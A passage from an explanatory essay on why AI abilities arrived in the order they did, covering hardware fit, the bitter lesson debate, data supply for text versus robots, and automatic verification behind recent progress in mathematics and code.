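Hooker regards neural networks as the clearest case of good ideas held back by a lack of suitable machines. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. But the field took roughly two more decades to accept deep networks, which have many layers, as promising. The processors of the time moved data to and from memory too slowly for the matrix multiplications that such networks need. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited programs based on logical rules, and others died out because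 too few customers wanted them. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages most AI students had to learn, were also convenient for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

Nobody can run an experiment that changes the tools and keeps the idea the same, but this comes close. Networks similar to those of 1989 did badly on the old machines and well on the new ones, so the earlier failures were poor evidence that the idea was bad. Hardware explains only part of the delay, however. Hooker cites research from 2004 onwards that ran neural networks on graphics chips, so suitable tools existed for some years before the 2012 result. The chips were still improving during those years, and ImageNet did not yet exist in 2004. Reputation also affected how long researchers neglected neural networks.

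It is difficult to generalise from this example. We know that neural networks were a good idea on the wrong hardware because the right hardware eventually arrived. Nobody has run today's unsuccessful ideas at a comparable scale, so some may be equally good, though many are probably bad. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would succeed on different hardware. Her argument shows that failure on existing machines is weak evidence against an idea, but it doesn't provide evidence that the idea is good.

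### Capsule networks

Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed for vision in 2017. An ordinary convolutional network can detect eyes, a nose and a mouth but doesn't keep good track of how they fit together. A capsule is a small group of units that describes a part of an object with several numbers, such as its position, angle and size. Each capsule uses these numbers to predict the larger object that the part belongs to. When the predictions of several capsules agree, a procedure called routing by agreement sends more of their output to the higher-level capsule for that object. For example, if the capsules for a nose and a mouth both predict a face in the same place, more of their output goes to the capsule for the face.

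The steps in a capsule network do not reduce easily to a few large matrix multiplications. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on specialised chips. The easiest way to run them in the two main AI programming frameworks was to combine operations the frameworks already supported, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. The alternative was to have a program generate new code for the chip. When Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour's search. They described a "performance cliff" that researchers meet when they try calculations nobody has yet identified as important.

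Other researchers traced the problem to particular steps. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) identified routing as the main bottleneck on graphics chips. Several teams then devised faster routing, but *Learning with Capsules* (2022) points out that the predictions are also slow to compute on these chips. Engineers have also tried changing the hardware. *CapsAcc* (2018) presented a chip designed for capsule networks, on the grounds that existing AI chips handled routing and some other steps poorly.

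This evidence shows that capsules were expensive to run, but not whether they were worth the expense. A good idea on slow hardware should still show some advantage in small trials, such as better accuracy after the same number of training examples, even if each example takes longer. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) reports a small trial by three students who had 14 graphics chips between them. Their capsule networks reached 91.1% accuracy on photographs of house numbers but only 68.5% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The students later learned that their code departed from the original design, so these results are weak evidence about capsules, though they do show that a determined student could try capsules on ordinary graphics chips. The hardware made large experiments expensive, and weak early results gave people little reason to pay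 for them.

### Chips designed around existing models

Now that companies design chips for AI, the hardware lottery is less a matter of luck and more a feedback loop. Hooker reported that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and that this investment paid off only if the chip's intended use lasted more than three years. A cautious designer will therefore build for models that already sell. Google's TPU, for instance, is essentially a matrix-multiplying core attached to fast memory, according to JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*.

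The transformer, the design behind most current language models, fits such chips well. Older recurrent networks read a passage one word at a time, so the calculation for the 500th word had to wait for the 499th. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage together, mostly through matrix multiplication. Engineers also adjust the details of a model to suit the machine it will run on. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, documentation for Google's training software, advises users to consider a model's dimensions together with how they divide the work among chips, and gives examples for three generations of TPU.

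Writing for Computer Architecture Today, the Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg offer two views of this. Neural networks may have won on merit, because they gave better results as people ran them on larger machines, in which case concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up progress for everyone. Or the field may have become a monoculture, in which nobody uses different hardware because software doesn't support it, and software doesn't support it because nobody uses it. They lean towards the second view and recommend making AI chips more flexible.

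The fast feedforward network saves arithmetic but suits current chips badly. It replaces a large layer with many small blocks and uses a series of yes-or-no decisions to send each input to just one of them. Ten decisions are enough to choose among 1,024 blocks, so the network does roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic. But if 1,000 inputs scatter evenly across the blocks, the chip still has to fetch more than half of the weights, and it uses most of those for only one or two inputs. Hardware built for large, dense multiplications would lose much of the saving while it waited for memory.

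A sufficiently good method could still overcome this disadvantage. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg note that chips became about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020, and that a single improved algorithm for finding similar items in a database brought a comparable gain. Someone would probably be willing to build a chip for a method that promising. More modest improvements are easier to dismiss, because a method that is twice as good in principle but eight times slower in practice will look like a failure.

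Even mainstream models do not always fit the chips designed for them. Sail Research found that Google's TPU v6e offers a lot of matrix arithmetic for its price but has only 32 gigabytes of memory, barely enough for a model with 16 billion weights. Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized language model, therefore has to be split across several chips, and the relatively slow links between them can become the bottleneck.

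### The human design that remained

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected Sutton's account in *A Better Lesson*, published about a week later. He argued that people had moved their ingenuity to other parts of the work. His leading example was convolution, because human designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. This reduces the number of weights a network needs. Suppose a layer takes in a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels and produces an output of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer needs 40,000 × 40,000 weights, or 1.6 billion. A convolution that slides one 5-by-5 filter across the image needs 25 weights.

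Brooks also pointed to the people who design networks, plan their training and label their data. Labels marking which pictures contain stop signs are human knowledge too, even if nobody wrote that knowledge down as a rule. He therefore thought any comparison of methods should count everything the methods require, including human effort and electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

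Sutton's essay already allows for part of this. It notes that modern networks retain convolution, and it recommends building in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. Convolution falls between the two, because it contains a fact about images, but a very general one that does not limit what a larger network can learn from more pictures, as a hand-written description of a cat would. Later work has moved further in Sutton's direction, since transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images can match convolutional networks given enough training data. The safest version of the lesson is that human knowledge lasts if it becomes more useful as compute grows, which is compatible with Brooks's examples.

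Brooks's forecasts have been less accurate. He warned that chips were improving more slowly and that training was becoming too expensive for even large university departments, and he did not think further progress could be sustained this way. Training did become too expensive for most universities, but companies paid for it, and the resulting models have solved research problems in mathematics. His concern about power still matters for robots, which have to carry their computers and batteries.

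### Whether language models fit the lesson

Many AI researchers took *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for ever larger language models, but Sutton himself is doubtful. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that these models use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them. If he is right, language models would be another method based on human knowledge that was overtaken, as hand-written chess rules were.

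Patel replied that the two approaches can work together. A model that has learned from human text already gets some answers right, so reinforcement learning has something to strengthen. Sutton accepted that nothing in principle prevents this but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because people become attached to it. The Go programs give his view some support. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and was stronger.

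So far, Patel's position has held up better outside games. Companies still start with human text and add reinforcement learning, and the resulting models have proved new theorems. Sutton had already distinguished mathematics from learning how the physical world behaves, because he regards it as closer to pure computation. A robot has to pull on a stuck drawer to find out what happens, because it can't calculate the result from axioms. His prediction about experience is therefore still open for physical skills.

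It is also hard to say what would prove the lesson wrong. If language models continue to improve, their success will seem to support general methods and large amounts of compute, but if something else replaces them, Sutton can count them as another failure of methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. During those 70 years, the compute available to researchers kept growing, and the methods that won could make use of it. In Go, they could use it to play an unlimited number of games. Language models have so far depended on what people have written, and Sutton wonders whether they will reach the limits of that supply.

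## Existing data and why fluent language came before capable robots

AI companies paid almost nothing to have their training text written, because other people had already written it for their own purposes. Much of it was digital, so a program could copy it in bulk. Nobody had a comparable stock of recorded robot movements. This difference in supply is the simplest explanation for why machines wrote fluent English years before they could tidy a kitchen.

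### Why text was cheap

OpenAI's GPT-1, an early predecessor of today's chatbots, learned from about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels, according to a Wired profile excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). The books' writers had, without intending to, supplied its training material, because the model learned by guessing each next word and the text already contained the correct one. In the sentence "The plumber turned off the water before she removed the pipe", grammar is enough to guess that a noun follows "removed the", but a model has to know something about plumbing to expect "pipe".

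In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also learns general ways of solving problems from the patterns in the text. He values the problem-solving methods much more and suspects that the facts sometimes get in the way.

Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, according to Patel. A token is a word or part of a word, and at the usual rough rate of three-quarters of a word per token, this comes to about 11 trillion words. Commissioning that much new writing at two cents a word would cost about $220 billion. Training on so much text is an extremely inefficient way to learn a language, but this mattered little because the text already existed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that children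 meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many.

### How scarce data limits a larger model

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

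Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. *A* and *B* set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little text, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly those losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

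The original values for these constants were wrong because the program that fitted the formula stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that those values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's team had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio supported by the team's two other methods. The corrected values, *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658, agree with the ratio of 20. Researchers still use this kind of formula widely, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

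The table shows the corrected formula's results for Chinchilla, the earlier DeepMind model Gopher, and two hypothetical models trained on a hundredth of Chinchilla's text.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
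| Chinchilla's size, scarce text | 70 | 14 | 0.081 | 0.405 | 2.304 |
| Ten times larger, scarce text | 700 | 14 | 0.037 | 0.405 | 2.259 |

With only 14 billion tokens, making the model ten times larger reduces the loss by 0.045. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 2.22, much worse than Chinchilla's. The constants describe text and would differ for robot data, but a robot's network will also gain little from extra size if a shortage of examples causes most of its errors.

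Gopher and Chinchilla took the same compute to train, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives the approximate token count for Gopher used here. The extra text had been available to Gopher's makers too, but developers at the time concentrated on enlarging their models and kept the amount of data roughly constant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an earlier study had encouraged this because it drew its conclusions from models that had not finished training. For a few years, researchers had more text than they used. Developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per weight. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on more than 200, which makes sense for a company with many users, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

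### What it costs to record a robot

Training a robot by example requires records of what its cameras and other sensors picked up and which motor commands followed. These records usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs the data. Each demonstration takes as long as the task itself, and someone has to reset the scene before the next one, for example by putting dishes back. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, calls data the biggest constraint on general-purpose robot models.

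According to the report, AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, runs about 100 teleoperated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day. If all of them ran that long every day, they would record 1,700 hours a day, or about 620,000 hours a year. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 730 million hours to read Llama 3's training text, and AgiBot's fleet would need nearly 1,200 years to record that many hours of movement. The comparison is crude because an hour of robot video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though most of the video barely changes from one moment to the next.

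Collecting more demonstrations of a few tasks is affordable. A million would take about 33,000 hours and cost $1.3 million, assuming that each takes two minutes, including resetting the scene and discarding failures, and that the operator, supervision and wear on the robot together cost $40 an hour. Ten million would cost about $13 million, and a fleet like AgiBot's could record them in under seven months. If the exponent for text also applied to robots, this tenfold increase would remove 57% of the loss caused by limited data.

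These assumptions are generous because they leave out variety. Ten million demonstrations from the same 50 kitchens may not prepare a robot for a new one where the drawers stick and something blocks the sink. Recording in thousands of homes means transporting robots, getting permission and paying for breakages, so each hour could cost several times as much. Text came from millions of writers with different subjects and habits, so its buyers got that variety at no extra cost.

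### What OpenAI expected to work

OpenAI's early years come close to a natural experiment, because one organisation worked on games, robots and language. In its first year, OpenAI (2016) published goals that included a robot that could do basic housework, a single agent that could play many games, and an agent that could carry out complex spoken or written requests. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The founders noted that nobody yet had a promising algorithm for holding a conversation.

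They also expected agents to learn language by acting. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), the latter an OpenAI researcher, proposed that agents should learn to use language as one of several tools for achieving goals in a shared environment. The published goals did not include training a model to predict ordinary text.

OpenAI (2024) released private emails during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now." By June 2017 he was enthusiastic about self-play, which he said gave researchers "something out of nothing", because agents competing under simple rules become ever harder opponents for each other. He promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. A month later he wrote that robotics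 should be "completely solved" within three years. He also expected convincing chatbots and the proof of a long-standing theorem by then.

Sutskever was writing to a major donor, so he had reason to sound confident, but the company's work matched his words. Its program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017, and in January 2018 co-founder Greg Brockman described self-play as a "credible path" that Dota and AlphaGo had validated. By April, work on the full game was going so well that some staff thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

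Language came up late in these messages. In December 2018 Sam Altman, another co-founder, mentioned "fast progress on language" to Musk only after telling him about the next Dota tournament and plans to demonstrate all three robot-hand tricks. He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue program the following year.

The hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, at least a year after Sutskever's deadline. OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020, and its head, Wojciech Zaremba, revealed this on a podcast in 2021. He said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that robotics had lacked it. According to the transcript in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, the team at first believed that reinforcement learning on data the robots generated themselves would take them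 very far. But by 2021 Zaremba thought pretraining could make a model more intelligent at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and robots had nothing comparable to pretrain on.

Karpathy's own project at OpenAI, which tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, had a similar problem. He now thinks it was far too early, because an untrained agent almost never earned a reward it could learn from. If a task needs ten correct clicks in a row and each step offers 20 choices, random clicking succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts. Companies now build such agents on top of language models, which were trained on enough written instructions to make sensible first attempts. Karpathy called the field's early focus on games "a misstep".

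OpenAI's leaders wanted household robots and believed in agents, but language capabilities advanced faster than either. This is fairly strong evidence that technical feasibility helped determine which capabilities came first. The bet on games was also reasonable, because a program can generate data by playing a game as often as its makers like.

This is only one company's history, and Zaremba gave other reasons for the closure. He said that video needed far more compute than text, and that a model large enough to understand it might run too slowly to control a robot. He preferred fields with one or two such obstacles to a field with several. He also said that a company devoted to robotics would probably have continued. The decision did not depend on data alone, because OpenAI was aiming for general intelligence and had a faster way to pursue it.

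Researchers were also partly responsible for the shortage. Zaremba said that if he ran a robotics company, he would hire people to operate robots, collect a million trajectories (recordings of complete attempts) and train on those. He thought researchers were so excited by reinforcement learning that they almost shied away from learning by imitation. On the estimate above, a million demonstrations would cost $1.3 million. Robots cost more in 2017, but Sutskever was then asking for about $12 million worth of graphics chips, so OpenAI could probably have afforded the recordings. Nobody knows whether they would have been enough without the pretrained models that robots can use today.

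### Robots in 2026

The *AI Index* reports that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, but that figure comes from a computer simulation, with no physical robots involved. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats it and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. The 12% is a result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities that simulated robots attempt in simulated homes. The activities were chosen by asking people what they would like robots to do. In the 2025 contest, the best team's system fully completed 12.4% of the contest's tasks and achieved about 26% of the required goals when partial success counted.

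The report contrasts this with RLBench, where the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time after 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks. Both benchmarks are simulations, so task length is a more likely reason for the gap than the report's distinction between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. RLBench tasks, such as stacking objects, are shorter than household activities. A robot that completes each step 89.4% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would finish a 19-step chore only about 12% of the time. The close match with the household result is a coincidence, since the two benchmarks use different robots and methods, but the calculation shows how a robot can succeed at most individual steps and still fail at most long chores.

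Most leading robot models are vision-language-action models, in which a single network takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. π0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025, folds laundry on different kinds of robot without retraining for each task. Nvidia's GR00T models and Google's Gemini Robotics take a similar approach. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, credits language interfaces and better vision for much of the improvement since 2016, when he was teaching a robot to play checkers, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Progress built on readily available text and images has therefore also made robots easier to build.

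Simulation is one way to avoid recording real robots. OpenAI's hand already relied on it, and Nvidia's Cosmos now goes further by using a trained model to generate scenes with roughly realistic physics. But a robot can learn the simulator's mistakes, such as a towel that slides too easily. Making practice easy to repeat is also not enough. Any team can rerun BEHAVIOR-1K's simulated kitchens without paying for broken plates, and the best robot still failed at most chores.

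Existing video of people doing housework is plentiful and varied, which makes it the closest thing robots have to the internet's text. It shows where a hand went but not how hard it gripped or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Zaremba suggested in 2021 that powerful video models might help robotics advance, and such models now exist. The *AI Index* describes a test of more than 18,000 clips generated by Google's Veo 3, in which the model could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without training on either task. This suggests that a model can learn some physics from video alone, but generating a plausible picture of a folded shirt still doesn't give a robot the movements and force needed to fold one.

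### Other explanations for the delay

Hardware is only part of the explanation for why capable robots came later, though robot hands wear out and most have a poor sense of touch. Simulated robots fail at most household activities even though their parts don't wear out. Teleoperation is even better evidence, because whenever an operator gets a robot to complete a chore, its body must have been good enough for that chore. Robots can also do useful work in places where little changes. Figure AI's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Hardware still matters indirectly, since slow and fragile machines make every demonstration more expensive. Prices are falling, with Unitree's G1 humanoid starting at $13,500 and its smaller R1 at $4,900.

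Safety works in much the same way. Its main effect so far has probably been to slow down practice, because someone has to supervise a robot that is learning to use a stove. ResponsibleRobotBench, a 2025 benchmark of 23 tasks with electrical, chemical and other hazards, counts only attempts that are both successful and safe. The best model tested, the now outdated GPT-4o, scored 64%. Safety can't explain why simulated robots are not capable yet, though it would be a good reason to keep a capable robot out of people's homes.

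In an interview with Lex Fridman, Brockman attributed the gap between physical and digital work largely to how quickly people can try something, see the result and try again. This is hard to separate from a shortage of data, because slow trials produce few examples. But even a robotics team with plenty of recordings would find its mistakes more slowly than a programmer who can test a new idea about language within hours.

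Lower investment is harder to rule out as a cause. OpenAI's decision moved people and money away from robots, and other companies could see how well language models were doing. But in this case the difficulty led to the drop in investment, since OpenAI had funded robotics from the start and left after several years of trying. Investors are now interested in humanoids again, which will help test whether a lack of money was holding robots back. AgiBot has made about 10,000, and if companies can sell imperfect robots for simple jobs, those robots will record new data as they work. Cars had this advantage from the beginning, because people drive them every day anyway and cameras can record what the drivers do.

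The remaining explanation is the head start evolution gave people in seeing and moving, which Erdil expected to produce the same order. It probably works together with the supply of data. Evolution helps determine how many examples a machine needs to catch up with a person, and the supply determines whether it can get that many. Language models need vastly more words than a child does, and enough text was available. A toddler learns to pick up unfamiliar toys after a few years of practice. If robots learn movement as inefficiently as language models learn language, they will need far more practice than anyone has recorded.

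## Automatic checking and the rapid progress in mathematics and code

Recorded data mostly teaches a model to do what people have already done. To go further, the model has to learn from its own attempts, which requires someone or something to score them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score attempts in seconds at almost no cost. Two AI researchers have generalized this into a rule about which abilities arrive first.

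### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei argued that differences like this strongly affect what AI learns. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

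Wei gave five conditions that make a task easy to check. Everyone has to agree on which solutions are good. A check must take no more than a few seconds, and a computer must be able to run many checks at once. The score has to follow the real quality of a solution closely, and a slightly better solution should earn a slightly higher score. Many tasks don't meet all five conditions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

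People can make a task easier to verify by preparing the check in advance. Reading a program for mistakes is slow, but a good set of tests can check it almost instantly, and an answer key does the same for answers in a maths competition. How easily a task can be verified therefore depends partly on the task itself and partly on whether someone has prepared a check.

Four months later, in *Verifiability*, Karpathy contrasted this with an older rule. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify every step, as in bookkeeping or typing. A neural network needs a score to improve, not a list of steps, so Karpathy expects it to automate whatever people can verify. The system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Otherwise, he thinks, a skill has to come from imitation or happen to carry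 over from training on other tasks.

Wei's conditions are all about the check, while Karpathy's also cover the attempt, which is the slow and expensive part for a household robot.

### One round of reinforcement learning with a verifier

Companies use different versions of this training, but a common one starts by giving the model a problem and having it write a group of separate solutions, say 16. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier then gives each solution a score, *r*, which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program works out the group's average score, *m*, and subtracts it:

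advantage = *r* − *m*.

The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in each solution slightly more likely in future if its advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment. This process repeats with new problems many thousands of times.

Suppose one of the 16 solutions in the group passes. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the successful solution has an advantage of 0.9375 and each failure has one of −0.0625. The successful solution therefore influences training much more than any single failure does. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem doesn't change the model's weights.

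The model only learns from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. At a success rate of 1%, that chance drops to 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%. Very easy problems have the same drawback, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time produces a mixed group only 15% of the time. Developers therefore want problems of medium difficulty, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

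Developers can also make more attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, they need about 820 attempts to get back to a 56% chance of at least one success. For one round on one problem, checking those attempts costs $8.20 with a program that costs a cent per check, or $41,000 with an expert who charges $50 per check. A cheap verifier lets a model learn from problems it almost never solves, but not from problems it never solves, which is why developers pretrain the model first.

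The procedure strengthens or weakens a solution as a whole, so if the verifier checks only the final answer, a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same score as a sound one. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks every step.

### Search, competitions and the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei considers perhaps the best public example of his idea, uses a verifier without retraining the language model. The model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check. One suitable problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping, and the size of the outer one gives a graded score. It doesn't matter if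 the system does well only on the problem it practices on, which would usually worry researchers, because that is the problem people want solved.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, competitors write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, and people usually mark them. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal scores. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. In 2026 several AI systems got a perfect 42, according to the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), which does not say who marked their solutions.

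Software checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people had to check that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean. Eight days earlier, as Torres recounts, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had set out four tests for claimed proofs. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by it, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must not depend on a fault in Lean. Only the first test needs human judgment. Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, the shared library, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved the same statement. Two of the proof checkers that accepted his work have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

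The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check on university computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on. His readable account of the proof has been harder to produce. The draft of 22 November, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

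### Old assumptions and old theorems

In October 2026, a method that Claude discovered overturned two long-standing assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and decades of work had produced only small savings. Researchers came to assume that nobody could bring the exponent below 2, and they used this to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The second assumption concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

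These savings are far too small to be useful in practice. If the two methods were otherwise equal, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new 3SUM method halved the work. Nobody could confirm such a gain by timing a program, so it can only be established by proof. Both people and machines checked this proof. The two authors worked to understand, simplify and strengthen Claude's algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

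The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses a formula from 1981. Many specialists had come to consider the problem it solves one of the most reliably hard in their field. That belief may have discouraged some attempts, but it doesn't explain the whole delay, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work a proof checker can save. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A German prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof that looked right, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles another year to repair.

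Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude translated a simplified version of Wiles's proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected the translation to take years. Lean checked the result, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. The project needed coordination as well as automatic checking. In early attempts, the many copies of Claude working on the proof lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others, so each copy could see what to prove next.

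### Programs that cannot crash

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, much cheaper. He considered writing these proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker will reject any nonsense a model invents and the model can try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The company and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a small sample of the possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, it would need more than a year to try every six-byte input. The proofs cover every input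 below 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Claude wrote them in a few weeks, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

By comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, but they proved much more: that seL4 does what its specification says. Claude's proofs show only that the tested parts of each library exit normally on a simplified model of one kind of computer, and a program can exit normally after giving the wrong answer. The fuzz tests also saved Claude the considerable work of deciding what to prove, because engineers had already chosen which parts of each library to test and what counted as a failure.

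Many faults in software have no such ready-made test. Suppose an online shop lets customers use the same discount code twice. The program doesn't crash, and nothing in the code shows that the discount is wrong unless someone has written down the shop's rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them. The company tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

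In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specification, which means stating exactly what a program should do. In one case they discuss, Claude needed only a few short prompts to formalise a piece of Anthropic's own software and produce 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them did not show that the rest of the code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. Their point is still sound, because a proof checker can't detect that someone has given it the wrong thing to check.

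This partly brings back Karpathy's older rule, because people no longer have to specify how to do a task but still have to specify what counts as success. It is easy to specify what a crash is, but hard to specify what it means for a program to do what its users want.

### Judging research proposals

A choice of research project is even harder to check than code. Experts disagree about proposals, and it can take years of work to find out who was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

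Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 4% chance of matching the labels 60% of the time, and the chance is higher for the best of several guessers. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model had any judgment, though it was clearly worse than people. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reported on a rerun with three newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by several points, so the newer models may not be worse judges than the old one. But they showed no sign of the progress AI was making in mathematics during the same months.

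The experts' own 77% shows part of the problem. If people often disagree about which proposal is better, a model trained on one expert's choices will learn some of that expert's quirks, and a model with excellent judgment would still lose marks. Even specialists don't meet Wei's first condition, that everyone agrees on what is good.

### How well the law holds up

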